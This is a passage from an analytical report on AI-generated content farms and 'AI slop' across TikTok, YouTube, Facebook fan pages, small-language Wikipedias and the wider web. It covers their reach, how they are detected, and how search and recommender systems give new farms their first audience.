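| Health | 33.8% |
| History | 33.5% |
| Five other categories | above 10% |
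| Eight other categories | 10% or less |
| Fitness | 1.6% |
| Music | 1.5% |
| Fashion | 1.3% |

Kapwing also opened a new TikTok account and classified the first 500 videos in its feed. It judged 294 of them, or 59%, to be AI slop. The same experiment on YouTube Shorts, YouTube's feed of brief videos, had found 104 out of 500, or 21%. Each figure comes from one account, although Tubefilter's *Nearly 60% of videos recommended to new TikTok accounts are AI slop* (2026) refers to several on TikTok. The YouTube test took place about seven months earlier, so the spread of AI video since then may explain part of the gap.

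The new account's feed had a much higher share of AI slop than the tag pages would suggest. Even if every unnamed category had the highest share the table allows, a feed drawn equally from all 20 categories would have been only about 21% AI slop. To reach 59%, TikTok's recommender must have favoured children's videos, subjects outside the 20 categories, AI-made videos within each category, or some mixture of these. Exposure can therefore be high even when AI videos are a minority in most topics.

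For the earlier YouTube study, Kapwing's *AI Slop Report*, the company examined the 100 top trending channels in each country in October 2025. According to The Daily Dot's *Make it stop*, 278 of the 15,000 channels were AI slop, or just under 2%, and they had 63 billion views between them. Kapwing highlighted these countries:

| Country | AI slop channels in the top 100 | Their subscribers | Their views |
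|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 20 | – | 5.34 billion |
| Egypt | 14 | – | – |
| South Korea | 11 | – | 8.45 billion |
| United States | 9 | 14.47 million | 3.39 billion |
| Spain | 8 | 20.22 million | 2.52 billion |
| Brazil | – | 12.56 million | – |

A country's rank depends on the measure. Pakistan had two and a half times as many of these channels as Spain, but Spain's had the most subscribers of any country and South Korea's had the most views. One successful channel can change a country's total. Three Minutes Wisdom, which shows cute pets defeating wild animals, supplied nearly a quarter of South Korea's views with only 140 videos. The totals don't show where the viewers live. The channel with the most subscribers, Cuentos Facinantes, is based in the United States, but its videos are in Spanish and borrow from the Japanese cartoon series *Dragon Ball*.

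The most popular channels in the study don't fit the idea of an underserved niche very well. The most-viewed channel, India's Bandar Apna Dost, had 2.07 billion views for its videos of a realistic monkey in human situations. Kapwing estimated that it earns $4.25 million a year, based on an average payment per thousand views. People watch these videos for entertainment rather than information, so a scarcity of reliable sources is hardly relevant.

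### Three explanations

Three explanations could account for which topics attract AI video, and they make different predictions:

| Explanation | Topics that should have the highest share of AI video |
|---|---|
| Coverage is scarce | Those with few reliable videos for the size of their audience |
| Demand is too large for any supply to satisfy | Those with the largest audiences, however good the coverage |
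| The format needs no person on camera | Those that suit narration, animation or stock footage |

At first sight, Kapwing's ranking fits the format explanation best. Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, notes that science, health and history videos rely heavily on illustration and voiceover, while fashion, music and fitness videos usually show a person doing something.

The tags within the Kids category follow the same pattern. Reviewers classified 97 of 100 videos under #cartoonkids as AI slop, and 83% of those under #cartoons and #babysong. The share was about one in ten under #babytok, the only one of these tags that depends on parents filming real babies.

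Demand doesn't easily explain the bottom of the ranking. Fitness, music and fashion were popular enough to make Kapwing's list, yet fewer than 2% of their videos were AI slop. A subject may still need a large audience to attract AI slop, but the study can't show this because it left out unpopular subjects.

The topics that attract the most synthetic channels do not seem to be short of other material. Museums, universities, broadcasters and health services have published a great deal about science, history and medicine. *Sesame Street* has been teaching children to count since 1969, yet one of the first videos under #preschoollearning used its characters for a lesson about counting cookies in which the numbers did not match the cookies.

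But Kapwing did not measure how much reliable video each topic had on TikTok, and its percentages are consistent with a version of the scarcity explanation. If Kids and Fashion each had 1,000 AI videos, the percentages would imply about 740 human-made videos in Kids and 76,000 in Fashion. People can film an outfit in a minute at no cost, but animating a cartoon by hand takes a long time, so human-made cartoons may be scarce on TikTok compared with the number of children who want to watch them. On this view, AI slop is common in cartoons because human animation is expensive, and AI reduces that cost much more than it reduces the cost of filming yourself.

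Kapwing's method may also exaggerate the importance of format. Its reviewers looked for obvious AI visuals, which are probably easier to spot in a cartoon with misshapen lettering than in a video of a realistic person. They could have missed an AI-generated song if the person dancing to it was real. The Next Web reports that the music service Deezer flags more than 20,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, so Music's low share on TikTok doesn't mean AI-generated music is rare.

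History videos show that the need for a human presenter is becoming less of a barrier to synthetic channels. Chloe VS History has an AI-generated presenter so realistic that viewers easily mistake her for a real person. AI also writes the scripts, and viewers have complained about historical errors. Reliable material on history is plentiful, so the channel's appeal probably comes from the novelty of a modern young woman walking around in the past rather than a shortage of information. The channel isn't a clear case of a content farm, because its creator, Jonathan Laramy, talks openly to the press about using AI. But other producers can copy the method without disclosing it.

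### Sports fan pages

Sport has the best-documented cases of fabricated stories aimed at fans, mostly on Facebook. AFP's *Phony AI content stealing fan attention during baseball playoffs* identified 32 pages with names such as "Dodgers Dynasty" and "Yankee Nation" in October 2025. The pages had 248,000 followers in total and linked to websites full of ads and AI-generated articles. Most of the people running them were in Vietnam, although the pages listed American addresses and phone numbers, one of which belonged to a motel.

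Some of these pages belong to much larger operations. In *Facebook's News Slop Economy*, Lavigne, Desblancs-Patel and colleagues (2026) traced a network of 340 pages, also run largely from Vietnam, that posted invented stories about politics, celebrities and sport. The network had published 355,296 posts since the start of 2025 and drawn more than 95 million reactions, comments and shares, an average of only about 270 per post. The researchers checked 5,894 posts from the network's Canadian news pages and judged 54% false or unsupported.

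Reliable coverage of professional sport is plentiful, and the operators don't seem to choose teams that lack it. Duke (2026), in *Posts Saying Cheerleaders Shocked Social Media*, found nearly identical posts about a revealing photoshoot by the cheerleaders of 38 teams. AFP found the same story about a generous tip to a waitress told about stars of the Dodgers, the Yankees and the Red Sox. Alethea's *NFL Fan Free Zone* (2026) describes the same practice across nearly every major American league, on pages that publish 20 to 50 posts a day. Alethea sells software for monitoring such threats, so it has an interest in making them look serious, but its description matches the fact-checkers' findings.

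Swapping one team's name for another takes almost no work, so an operator has little reason to leave out any large team. The strategy is similar to covering a thousand counties with the same software, except that each team's version has a big audience.

Data voids can't explain why the operators chose baseball, because an invented story on any subject could be described as one. One example from AFP is the false claim that the Dodgers star Shohei Ohtani had built a $5 million dog sanctuary. Journalists can't debunk a story before someone invents it, so a fan who searches for this one will at first find only the fakes.

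In a few cases, reliable news was late. *Foreign disinformation operation targeting footy fans*, a fact-check by Reinwald and Banfield (2026), describes dozens of fake fan pages for Australian football and rugby league teams. When the Melbourne Storm player Tui Kamikamica went into hospital with a suspected stroke, one viral post announced his death in the club's name. Fans urgently wanted news, and his doctors and family had good reasons not to give constant updates. According to the club, even some of its players and staff shared the fake posts. But the same pages invented political rows involving healthy players, so delays in the news explain only some of what they published.

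People interviewed for Front Office Sports' *How Sports Became Ground Zero for AI Slop* (2026) attribute the spread of AI slop in sports to huge, loyal audiences and a year-round calendar. One of them, Alethea's C. Shawn Eib, adds that people have learned to doubt political posts but have had little reason to doubt sports news. If Eib is right, operators may be looking for the subjects readers are least suspicious of, which can include well-covered subjects as well as neglected ones.

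Pages may also change subject. In April 2026, AFP reported that several Vietnam-run accounts with tens of thousands of followers had moved from sport to Australian national politics. A researcher counting pages by topic would put such an account under sport or politics depending on when they checked it.

These cases can't show whether small fandoms attract fewer fakes, because fakes are more likely to be exposed where coverage is plentiful, as with local news sites. A fair test would compare clubs with similar numbers of supporters but very different amounts of press coverage. If scarce coverage attracts operators, the clubs with less coverage should have more fake pages per supporter.

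### Trailers for unreleased films

Fake film trailers are the best example of synthetic channels meeting demand before official coverage arrives. Two YouTube channels, Screen Culture in India and KH Studio in Georgia, specialised in AI-generated trailers for unreleased films. Together they had more than two million subscribers, according to heise online's *YouTube bans two popular channels over AI-generated fake trailers*. TheWrap's *YouTube Terminates 2 Channels Over Fake AI Movie Trailers* reported that they had well over a billion views when YouTube closed them in December 2025 for breaking its rules on spam and misleading descriptions.

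A film's studio is the only reliable source of its trailer and decides when to release it. Until then, fans who search for the trailer can find only fakes, reused clips and speculation. This void is like the one that follows breaking news, but it is predictable. The studio announces the film months or years ahead, so a channel has plenty of time to prepare and can be confident that people will search.

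The fakes did not depend entirely on that delay. *The Fantastic Four: First Steps* inspired 23 fake trailers from Screen Culture, and *YouTube Finally Shuts Down Established Deceptive Fake Trailer Makers* says that some of them ranked above the official one, so these must have competed with a reliable source that was already available. The number of versions also suggests that fans wanted more footage than the studio was willing to show, which fits the demand explanation.

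### Celebrity scandals and war news

Celebrity pages combine heavily covered events with questions that nobody can answer yet. *Celebrity slop* (Silverman, 2025) identified more than 100 foreign-run Facebook pages that used AI to spread false claims about famous people. When CBS announced the end of Stephen Colbert's late-night show, dozens of pages began inventing stories about him. One story, which claimed that he and the news presenter Rachel Maddow were planning a new show, drew more than 200,000 reactions, comments and shares. News organisations had covered the cancellation thoroughly, but they couldn't report what Colbert would do next.

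Other stories did not fill an information gap. A post repeating a false rumour about Vanessa Bryant, the widow of the basketball player Kobe Bryant, received more than 36 million views in four days. A *Wired* investigation found 120 YouTube channels with invented celebrity stories, according to Celebitchy's *Wired found 120 YouTube channels using AI for fake celebrity ragebait videos*.

Some operators move to a subject when its audience suddenly grows. The publication Indicator found 26 YouTube channels that used false claims and AI material to profit from the trial of the music producer Sean "Diddy" Combs. One of them, Pak Gov Update, had switched to the subject about two weeks earlier. Its video about the rapper Jay-Z, with AI narration and an invented quotation, got 113,000 views.

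Reporters covered the trial closely in writing, but there was little real video because American federal courts do not allow cameras at criminal trials. Counting articles would miss this kind of gap, where a topic is covered well in one format but not in another. Even so, the timing of Pak Gov Update's switch suggests that the size of the audience, rather than the shortage of video, attracted the channel.

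Synthetic channels can appear even on subjects that already have abundant video, such as war news. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes a coordinated network of channels about Russia's war in Ukraine, with synthetic presenters and scripts written by language models. In January 2026, one channel claimed that a Russian attack had completely destroyed the port of Mykolaiv. News about individual attacks can be slow and hard to verify, but the war as a whole is among the most heavily covered subjects in the world.

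### The "collapse" of Democratic-run states

*The AI ‘news’ accounts hyping a blue-state dystopia* (Tani, August 2026) describes YouTube channels that specialised in the supposed economic collapse of California, New York and Illinois, all "blue states", which usually vote Democratic. One channel said that Walmart was closing hundreds of stores in California, and President Donald Trump shared two of its clips. Others announced the closure of Ford and General Motors plants in California, although neither company has had a factory there in decades. One video combined unrelated news stories into a report that the bank Wells Fargo was leaving for Florida, and had nearly 300,000 views.

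These subjects already had plenty of coverage. *AI “news” channels are flooding YouTube with blue-state doom* (Stan, 2026) notes that CNN debunked the Walmart claim in January. Conservative media had also spent years producing stories, without AI, claiming that Democratic states were failing. Those stories didn't exhaust the demand, because a viewer who enjoys hearing that California is in decline can always watch another example, while someone who only wanted to know whether Walmart was closing its stores would need one good answer.

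Tani's follow-up, *Paid actors, AI writing* (2026), describes a network of about a dozen similar channels with more than 45 million views. Two researchers at Riddance AI, which tracks AI-made content, had noticed that the channels shared music, phrases and video formulas. Semafor, the news site where Tani works, connected the channels to Caleb Chan, whose companies hired actors to read scripts that appeared to come at least partly from language models. Chan says the company employs more than 50 people and takes no money from political clients. If its staff edit the scripts heavily, the channels may not count as AI content farms.

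The actors are evidence against a simple version of the format explanation. The researchers say the channels used real people to try to avoid YouTube's AI labels. One advertisement offered hosts $26 per video. Even if YouTube paid only $1 per thousand views, 26,000 views would cover that fee, and several of these videos got about 250,000 or more. A person on camera is therefore a small expense for a channel about national politics, but the same fee could easily be more than a video about a rural county would ever earn.

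It is harder to show that viewers were looking for confirmation of what they already believed. An internal dashboard for one channel, Victoria Foster, put its audience at 85% American, 80% male, and 80% over 55, but those figures don't cover political views. The Riddance researchers say the commenters were probably mostly real people, but nobody has surveyed the audience.

A bearded presenter called "Felmon" first appeared on a channel that attacked Trump, where one video got about 129,000 views. The channel stopped posting in May 2026, after its videos became less popular. A few weeks later, he was on a pro-Trump channel, New York Reports, criticising Democrats every day. Whoever arranged this probably switched sides to attract more viewers. Chan denies any connection with New York Reports. After YouTube removed 20 channels linked to the network, Chan described the work as an ideological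 project to expose "hypocritical socialists".

Similar videos cater to Trump's opponents. Indicator found two channels with deepfakes of Jack Smith, the former special counsel who prosecuted Trump, warning of legal trouble for Trump and his allies. The videos had recently drawn more than a million views. The two channels belonged to a group of 24 AI channels about courts and policing, with 1.7 billion views in total. It's unclear from these numbers which side's supporters watch more, partly because the staff of California's governor, Gavin Newsom, helped uncover many of the anti-Democratic channels while searching for videos that attacked him.

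## Are readers in languages other than English more exposed?

It is unclear whether readers in other languages are more exposed, because nobody appears to have measured how much content-farm output people read in each language. The available figures only describe what is on the web. In small languages, machine-translated text already made up a large share of the web before 2020, although much of it may not come from content farms and few people may read it. In large languages such as Italian, a content farm is easy to build, but AI text appears to be only about half as common across non-English pages overall as it is in English.

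### What counts as a small language

*BYOL* (2026) sorts languages by how many words they have in FineWeb2, a cleaned collection of web text for training language models. The lowest tier has at most 5 million words, about as many as 50 long novels. The next goes up to 2 billion, and the highest starts at 100 billion. A language's number of speakers is a poor guide to its tier. Icelandic has few speakers but a strong presence on the web, while Saraiki, which millions of people in Pakistan speak, has very little.

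Machine text probably reaches Saraiki and French readers in different ways. Few operators would write a site for Saraiki readers, but software can translate an existing English site into Saraiki along with dozens of other languages. French has enough readers and advertisers to support farms written for France, but those farms have to compete with a lot of reliable French material.

### One article in dozens of languages

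Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, looked for sentences that exist in many languages. They started with sentence pairs taken from web pages from 2017 to 2020. Software had found the pairs by converting each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that translations had similar numbers. The researchers then merged pairs that shared a sentence, so if "hello" matched "hola" in one pair and "olá" in another, all three went into the same group. This produced 2.2 billion groups, containing 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages.

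Of the translated sentences, 57.1% were in groups that covered at least three languages. That figure doesn't describe the whole web, since only 9.4% of all English sentences and 17.5% of French ones had any translation.

Translated sentences in languages with less text appeared in more languages. A translated sentence in one of the ten languages with the least text appeared in 8.6 languages on average, compared with 4.0 for the ten with the most.

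Thompson and colleagues concluded that machines had produced most of the translations of sentences that existed in many languages, because quality fell as the number of languages rose. On an automatic quality scale, translations averaged 74.5 when a sentence existed in two languages and 68.3 when it existed in eight or more. Human translators have no obvious reason to do worse work on a sentence because it has also been translated into other languages.

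Widely translated sentences also differed in topic. Linguists sorted 10,000 English sentences by topic, and "conversation and opinion" made up 22.5% of those that appeared in two languages and 40.1% of those that appeared in eight or more. The researchers searched the web for 100 of the widely translated sentences on that topic and found that most came from articles that took little expertise to write, such as tips for new boat owners or advice on deciding to be happy. The English showed no signs of translation, so the articles were probably written in English first. Thompson and colleagues think people wrote and translated them to earn advertising money. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the kind of article and did not trace who owned the sites or what they earned.

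Two mechanisms could explain why small languages have a larger share of this material. Someone who pays for a single translation will usually choose a big language, so a sentence tends to reach a small one only when somebody is translating into dozens. The other mechanism is arithmetic. Suppose an operator translates a million English sentences into 50 languages:

| | Sentences already online | Sentences added | Added share of the total |
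|---|---|---|---|
| Large language | 999 million | 1 million | 0.1% |
| Small language | 1 million | 1 million | 50% |

The operator in this example treats both languages the same and may know nothing about either. Half of the text in the smaller language ends up being machine-translated because there was so little text to begin with. A high share of machine text in a language is therefore weak evidence that anyone targeted that language because it had little competition.

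Many of the translations may also come from ordinary businesses, such as hotels and shops, that have installed translation plug-ins. The creators of ParaCrawl, another web collection, told Thompson and colleagues that simple rules for removing the output of common plug-ins filtered out most of their translated text in small languages supported by popular translation software. The matching software also favours machine translations over human ones, which may have inflated the machine share. The researchers had total sentence counts for only 54 of the 90 languages, so they could not calculate what fraction of all text was translated in the 36 smallest.

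Thompson and colleagues do not expect this pattern to hold for languages that translation software doesn't support, because nobody can mass-produce text in them. The languages most at risk may be those that software has only recently begun to translate, especially if it translates them badly.

### Wikipedias with few editors

The Greenlandic Wikipedia is one example of the damage bad machine translation can do. In September 2025, a committee of the Wikimedia movement accepted a proposal to close it. According to the decision, reproduced in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, Greenlandic has roughly 60,000 speakers, but only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades. Most articles were short or unintelligible. Experimental translators, and later tools such as Google Translate, had often produced nonsense, which one active administrator was left to find and delete.

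Wikipedia's small editions show how much machine text a language can accumulate when almost nobody is checking. Wikipedia is not itself a content farm, since it carries no advertising and records every edit. But for a language with little else online, it could be a large part of what a translation system or language model is trained on, so nonsense in its articles may lead to nonsense in later machine text.

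The most extreme cases predate language models. The Cebuano Wikipedia, in a language of the Philippines, has 6.1 million articles, more than any edition except the English one, and 245 active users, or about 25,000 articles for each user. The edition in Waray, another Philippine language, has 1.27 million articles and 80 active users. Lsjbot, a program run by Sverker Johansson, wrote most of the articles in both by filling templates with data on species, rivers and mountains. The Tagalog edition has only about 51,000 articles. The editions differ in size mostly because of where Johansson ran his program, which had little to do with how underserved their readers were.

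*Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) checked 889 articles across more Wikipedia editions for machine involvement. It flagged an article if its author had used Wikipedia's translation tool, if the account that created it had a name ending in "bot", or if such accounts made up most of its recent editors. Swahili had the highest share of flagged articles, at 41.5% (44 of 106), compared with 15% in Hindi, 13% in Vietnamese and 7% or less in most European editions. Swahili also covered the fewest of the concepts in the study.

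The European figures are rough because the researchers checked only 15 concepts in each of those editions, so 7% means a single article. An edition in which 20% of articles met the conditions would still have about a one-in-six chance of having at most one such article in the sample, although chance is unlikely to explain the low figures in most European editions. A flag also doesn't measure quality. A Swahili speaker who uses the tool to translate a sound English article, and then corrects the translation, is supplying the reliable content that readers lacked.

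Larger Wikipedia editions have enough people to check translations but can still fall behind. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model*, a 2026 study of the Korean Wikipedia, interviewed editors about WikiVault, a translation tool based on a language model. Korean editors already had rules for translated articles and had organised events to repair bad ones. One interviewee said 3,366 translations were still waiting for review. Another saw little need for extensive review because the tool's translations were hard to tell from their own.

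### Building a news farm in Italian

In a large market, an operator can do more than translate. In *AI 'News' Content Farms Are Easy to Make and Hard to Detect*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2024) tested how hard it is to make a model that writes Italian news. They deliberately started with an unpromising model, the first version of Meta's Llama, which was trained mostly on English and probably learned most of its Italian from the Italian Wikipedia. They trained it further on 40,000 Italian news texts, and estimated that repeating one of their training runs and generating the articles would cost as little as $100 in rented computing.

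They then recruited 93 native speakers online. For each question, participants read the opening of a real article and a continuation, then judged whether a machine had written the continuation. Humans had written half of the continuations, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Size of model | Readers' accuracy before Italian training | After Italian training |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 83.2% | 69.5% |
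| 65 billion parameters | 73.7% | 64.2% |

Before the extra training, the models sometimes switched to English mid-article, which made their texts easy to spot. In a sample of 100 machine-written texts from all four versions, 46 had no obvious language problems, though their facts were wrong in ways a reader might not notice without checking. Ordinary visitors to a content farm would probably be worse at spotting such texts than the participants, who knew some texts were artificial and were looking for them.

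Software did better than people, but under conditions that an outsider would rarely meet. The detection method DetectGPT had an accuracy of about 80%. It uses the probability that the model assigns to each word, so the investigator must have access to the farm's model. Puccetti and colleagues tried to get around this by training a substitute. They could make a good one with as little as 3% of the training texts, but only if they started from the same base model as the farm.

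They also trained classifiers on labelled examples of human and machine text. With 8,000 examples, the better classifier was right 84% to 92% of the time. With 2,000, most versions performed close to chance. An investigator would need thousands of articles from a farm to recognise its work reliably.

Puccetti and colleagues concluded in 2024 that there was no practical way to detect AI content farms. Commercial detectors have improved since then, though less for other languages than for English. In a test by Visokay and colleagues, Pangram 4 detected 70.8% of the AI-written texts in a non-English set that included Italian.

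The Italian experiment shows that by 2024, a shortage of models built for Italian no longer protected readers of the language. Puccetti and colleagues expected similar results only for languages about as well represented as Italian in a model's training data, such as Polish and Dutch. They didn't put their articles on a website, so the experiment didn't test whether an Italian content farm would find readers.

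### More AI text in English

Visokay and colleagues found that 32.8% of English-only pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, compared with 17.0% of pages with no English. This 15.8-point gap had grown from 0.6 points in February 2023 and 6.5 in January 2025. It was almost the same when they compared pages of similar length, on similar kinds of site, with similar numbers of important links. If weak competition drew operators to other languages, AI text should be more common on pages in those languages than on English ones.

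Detectors work less well outside English, which could create such a gap. The model that Visokay and colleagues used on every page caught about 72% of AI texts in English tests but only 36.3% in other languages. If 20% of pages in every language were AI-written and the model raised no false alarms, it would flag about 14% of English pages and 7% of the others. Those raw figures would wrongly suggest that AI text was twice as common in English.

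Visokay and colleagues adjusted their estimates for this, and a gap of 15.8 points remained. The gap would disappear if the detector caught only about 19% of non-English AI text instead of 36.3%. That is possible, since more than half of the non-English pages were in languages missing from their test sets, and the test texts came from models of about 2023. But they regard 36.3% as a minimum. If the true rate is higher, other languages have even less AI text than estimated.

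A more serious limitation is that the study combined all languages other than English into one group. If a language has very few pages, all of them could be machine-generated and the average would barely change. The result is good evidence that AI text isn't generally more common outside English, but it provides almost no evidence about individual languages such as Greenlandic or Swahili.

American newspapers show the reverse pattern. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* found AI text in 31.0% of non-English articles and 8.0% of English ones. To check whether machine translation raises the detector's scores, the researchers translated 300 English articles into 12 languages. The translations scored 13% lower on average than the originals, so translation doesn't seem to explain the difference. But two-thirds of the originals already contained AI text,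 so the average could hide a rise in scores among the human-written ones.

The two results are compatible. Web pages in languages other than English include those of large national publishers writing for their own majorities, while a US newspaper in one of these languages usually has a small budget and serves a minority. Waldfogel's theory is about such readers, whose tastes differ from their neighbours'. A publication's lack of money, more than its language, may lead it to use AI. Because the US papers are real newspapers, their readers may see a lot of AI text without ever visiting a content farm.

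*Beyond speculation* (2025) looked for machine-written text in social media posts that fact-checkers had examined. The share was highest in Polish (4.7%) and French (4.2%), although English and Spanish had the largest numbers of such posts. Neither Polish nor French is short of reliable news. The shares are also so low that a small difference between languages in the detector's false-alarm rate could change the order.

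### What draws a farm to a language

Advertisers generally pay less to reach people with less money to spend, which should discourage operators from entering many languages. But the price depends more on the reader than on the language, so a farm may earn more from an Icelandic reader than from a Hindi reader, and more from a Spanish speaker in Miami than from one in Bolivia. Nobody appears to have published what farms earn per view in different languages.

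Cheap translation can offset low advertising rates. The county farm described earlier paid 5 cents for each of its 7,300 articles and needed about five views per article to cover that cost at $10 per thousand views. Suppose it translates them all for half a cent each, or $36.50 in total, and advertisers in the new language pay only $1 per thousand views. Each article still needs about five views to cover its cost, because the ad rate and the cost per article have both fallen by 90%. The whole site therefore needs about 36,500 views a year. In a language with 60,000 speakers, more than half would have to open a page once a year, which is a lot for an unknown site. In Hindi, that many views would require only a tiny fraction of the audience.

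This suggests that large, poorer markets may be more attractive to content farms than small-language markets. Kapwing found more AI slop channels in Pakistan's top 100 than in the United States' top 100, which fits that idea, although many of those channels' viewers may live elsewhere.

Weak moderation and detection help a farm stay online. A detector that catches 36% of AI text leaves far more for human reviewers to find than one that catches 72%, and fewer people can review text in a small language. But weak detection also makes it hard to know whether farms have taken advantage, because a count would miss the most in the languages where they could hide most easily.

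Poor writing used to be a stronger barrier to content farms. Llama's lapses into English would have exposed an Italian farm in 2023, while the Korean editor could hardly tell a model's translation from a human one in 2026. Poor quality probably no longer keeps operators out of languages with plenty of text. It may still keep them out of the smallest languages, as the Greenlandic articles suggest, and readers there are at least likely to notice nonsense. If models improve in those languages too, machine text will become more useful and harder to recognise.

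Visokay and colleagues estimate that from January 2025 to August 2026, the share of English-only pages with AI text rose by 10.8 percentage points a year, compared with 4.8 on pages without English. If poor output had been the main thing holding AI text back in other languages, they should have started to catch up with English as models improved. Better models may have made it possible to publish AI text in those languages without making it worthwhile, or English-speaking publishers may have adopted AI faster.

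### The missing count

Testing the niche explanation across languages would require the ratio of content-farm pages to reliable pages in each language, and no such figures exist. NewsGuard's list isn't broken down by language, and the larger studies count all AI text or translations without separating out content farms.

Even that count would measure what is available rather than what people see, because many speakers of small languages read in a larger one. According to Eurac Research's *Greenland*, public authorities there often produce legal documents in Danish, and Greenlanders can go to university in Denmark, where Danish and English dominate academic life. A Greenlander looking up a medicine may never reach a Greenlandic page, good or bad. Chatbots can also send people to sources in English. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested chatbots on news from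 six regions, most of them non-English. English Wikipedia was the most cited source, and of the ten most cited sites, only Turkey's Anadolu Agency published mainly in another language.

For the smallest languages, people could do the count without a detector. Five million words is about 10,000 pages of 500 words. A fluent reader who spent two minutes on each could sort them all into farm pages, reliable pages and everything else in about nine working weeks. The raw web contains more text than a cleaned collection, so the real job would be larger, but a few people could still do it. In French, researchers would have to sample pages, and they would also need traffic data to know which ones anyone had opened.

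## How do search engines and recommenders give a new farm its first audience?

A search engine shows a new farm's pages when few other pages match a query, while a recommender shows them to some users to measure who likes them. Search therefore favours farms in underserved niches, as the niche explanation predicts, but recommenders favour anyone who publishes a lot, whatever the subject. In France, where researchers have measured the audience of AI-generated news sites most closely, most visits came through Google, and most daily readers also visited ordinary news sites.

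### Search results with few rivals

A search engine collects the pages that match a query, then ranks them by signals such as relevance and how many other sites link to them. If only three other pages match, a farm's page ranks fourth at worst, but if 10,000 pages match and the order is random, it has a one-in-1,000 chance of reaching the top ten. A new site will usually do worse, because hardly any other sites link to it.

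Search engines tend to rank recent pages higher when a query seems to be about news. This helps a farm that can publish a new version of a story every hour.

A page that ranks high for a rare query still gets few readers. If 60 people a month search for a county's school board and one in 15 clicks the fourth result, that result gets four visits a month. To draw a large audience, a farm needs either thousands of such pages or a page that ranks for a phrase many people suddenly start searching for.

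False stories can create such phrases, because people who doubt a story often look it up. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of these searches in five experiments. American participants judged whether popular news articles were true, and professional fact-checkers rated the same articles. Searching increased the share of participants who rated a false or misleading article as true, by the amounts shown in the table.

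| Experiment | Comparison | Age of the articles | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People encouraged to search and people who were not | Up to 48 hours | 5.7 points |
| 2 | The same people before and after searching | Up to 48 hours | 7.1 points |
| 3 | The same people before and after searching | 3 to 6 months | 6.6 points |
| 4 (Covid-19 stories) | The same people before and after searching | Up to 72 hours | 6.7 points |
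| 5 | People required to search and people who were not | Up to 72 hours | 10.7 points |

In the second experiment, 17.6% of those who had correctly called an article false changed their answer to true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed theirs to false.

The fifth experiment used a browser plug-in to record what Google returned. When people checked a false article, 38% saw at least one unreliable news site in the top ten results, compared with 15% when they checked a true one. Of the searches that used a false article's headline or web address, 77% returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. Excluding the original article from the results, the figures were 57% and 18%. Such searches made up only about 9% of the total, so by these figures they account for about a quarter of the searches that returned an unreliable site.

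One of the false articles claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Of the searches containing that phrase, 63% returned at least one unreliable site, while none of the searches that mentioned famine without "engineered" did. Like the strategic new terms described earlier, the phrase led to a data void, and counting articles about famine would not reveal this void.

The third experiment also casts some doubt on the idea that such voids fill quickly. Searching misled people about as much after several months as it had in the first two days, perhaps because no reliable source had ever covered many of these stories.

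These results concern unreliable sites in general, and even the last experiment used site ratings from August 2021, before AI content farms were common. The link between bad results and false belief is also only a correlation, since people who saw bad results may have differed from those who didn't. Searching doesn't always mislead people, and in *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 participants found misleading videos less credible after looking up their claims.

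### How a feed tests new videos

A recommender predicts what people will like based on what they and similar users have watched. Nobody has watched a new video, so the recommender has little data for predicting who will like it. Engineers call this the cold-start problem, and a common solution is to show the video to some users and record what they do.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Fresh Content Needs More Attention*, describe a system that Google engineers tested on a platform with billions of users:

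1. The feed reserves one slot for new or little-watched items.
2. A model guesses who might like each item by comparing its features with those of older items.
3. The system records how often people click on the item and stay for at least ten seconds.
4. After enough people have watched it, the item leaves the reserved slot and competes in the rest of the feed.

In a month-long experiment, the reserved slot increased the number of items shown more than 1,000 times a day by 7.2%. People spent 5.5% more time on items from small creators, while total time on the platform fell by only 0.12%. Creators also uploaded more, and the difference grew during the month. The engineers wanted to help good new material find viewers, but the slot can also help a new content farm, because it too starts as a small creator.

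A few hundred showings are enough to learn a lot about a video. A system for short videos, which Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem*, tested on live traffic, estimates each video's appeal like this:

*estimated satisfaction rate = (a + satisfied viewings) ÷ (a + b + all showings)*

The numbers *a* and *b* set the starting guess. In an invented example where *a* is 10 and *b* is 90, every new video starts at 10%. Two satisfied viewers among the first ten would raise the estimate only to 10.9%, but 75 among the first 500 would raise it to 14.2%. The engineers found that their estimates moved fastest during the first few hundred showings.

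### What a farm gets for 100 videos

Suppose a platform gives every new video 500 trial showings. Someone who makes one video a week gets 500 showings, while a farm that makes 100 gets 50,000 without paying for advertising. If each video has a 1% chance of becoming popular, the first creator has a 1% chance of a hit that week and the farm has a 63% chance of at least one.

The farm also learns which topic holds viewers best. Suppose it makes ten videos on each of ten topics, and each topic gets 5,000 showings. On nine of the topics, 10% of viewers watch to the end, and on the tenth, 12% do. The expected totals would be about 500 complete viewings for each of the nine topics and 600 for the tenth. Chance typically moves these totals by only about 20, so the tenth topic stands out, and the farm can drop the other nine and make 100 videos about it. With only one video per topic, the totals would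 be about 50 and 60, and chance could easily hide the difference.

This example works the same way however much reliable material a topic already has. The platform gives each video the same number of showings, whether it is about a famous footballer or a county that nobody covers. After the trial, competition matters more, but so does the size of the audience. A video for a small fandom might get a better satisfaction rate, particularly if the software is good at finding the fandom's members, but it will run out of viewers sooner.

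Real platforms give weak videos fewer trial showings. *Item Level Exploration Traffic Allocation in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) describes another Google system, in which new items compete only with each other for billions of trial showings. A model predicts whether each item will find an audience after its trial. Likely successes get only as many showings as they need, doubtful cases get the maximum, and likely failures get a smaller number that depends on how viewers react. If uploads grow faster than the supply of trial showings, likely failures get even fewer. A farm would receive far fewer than 50,000 showings if the model predicted that all its videos would fail, but a farm with passable videos would lose less.

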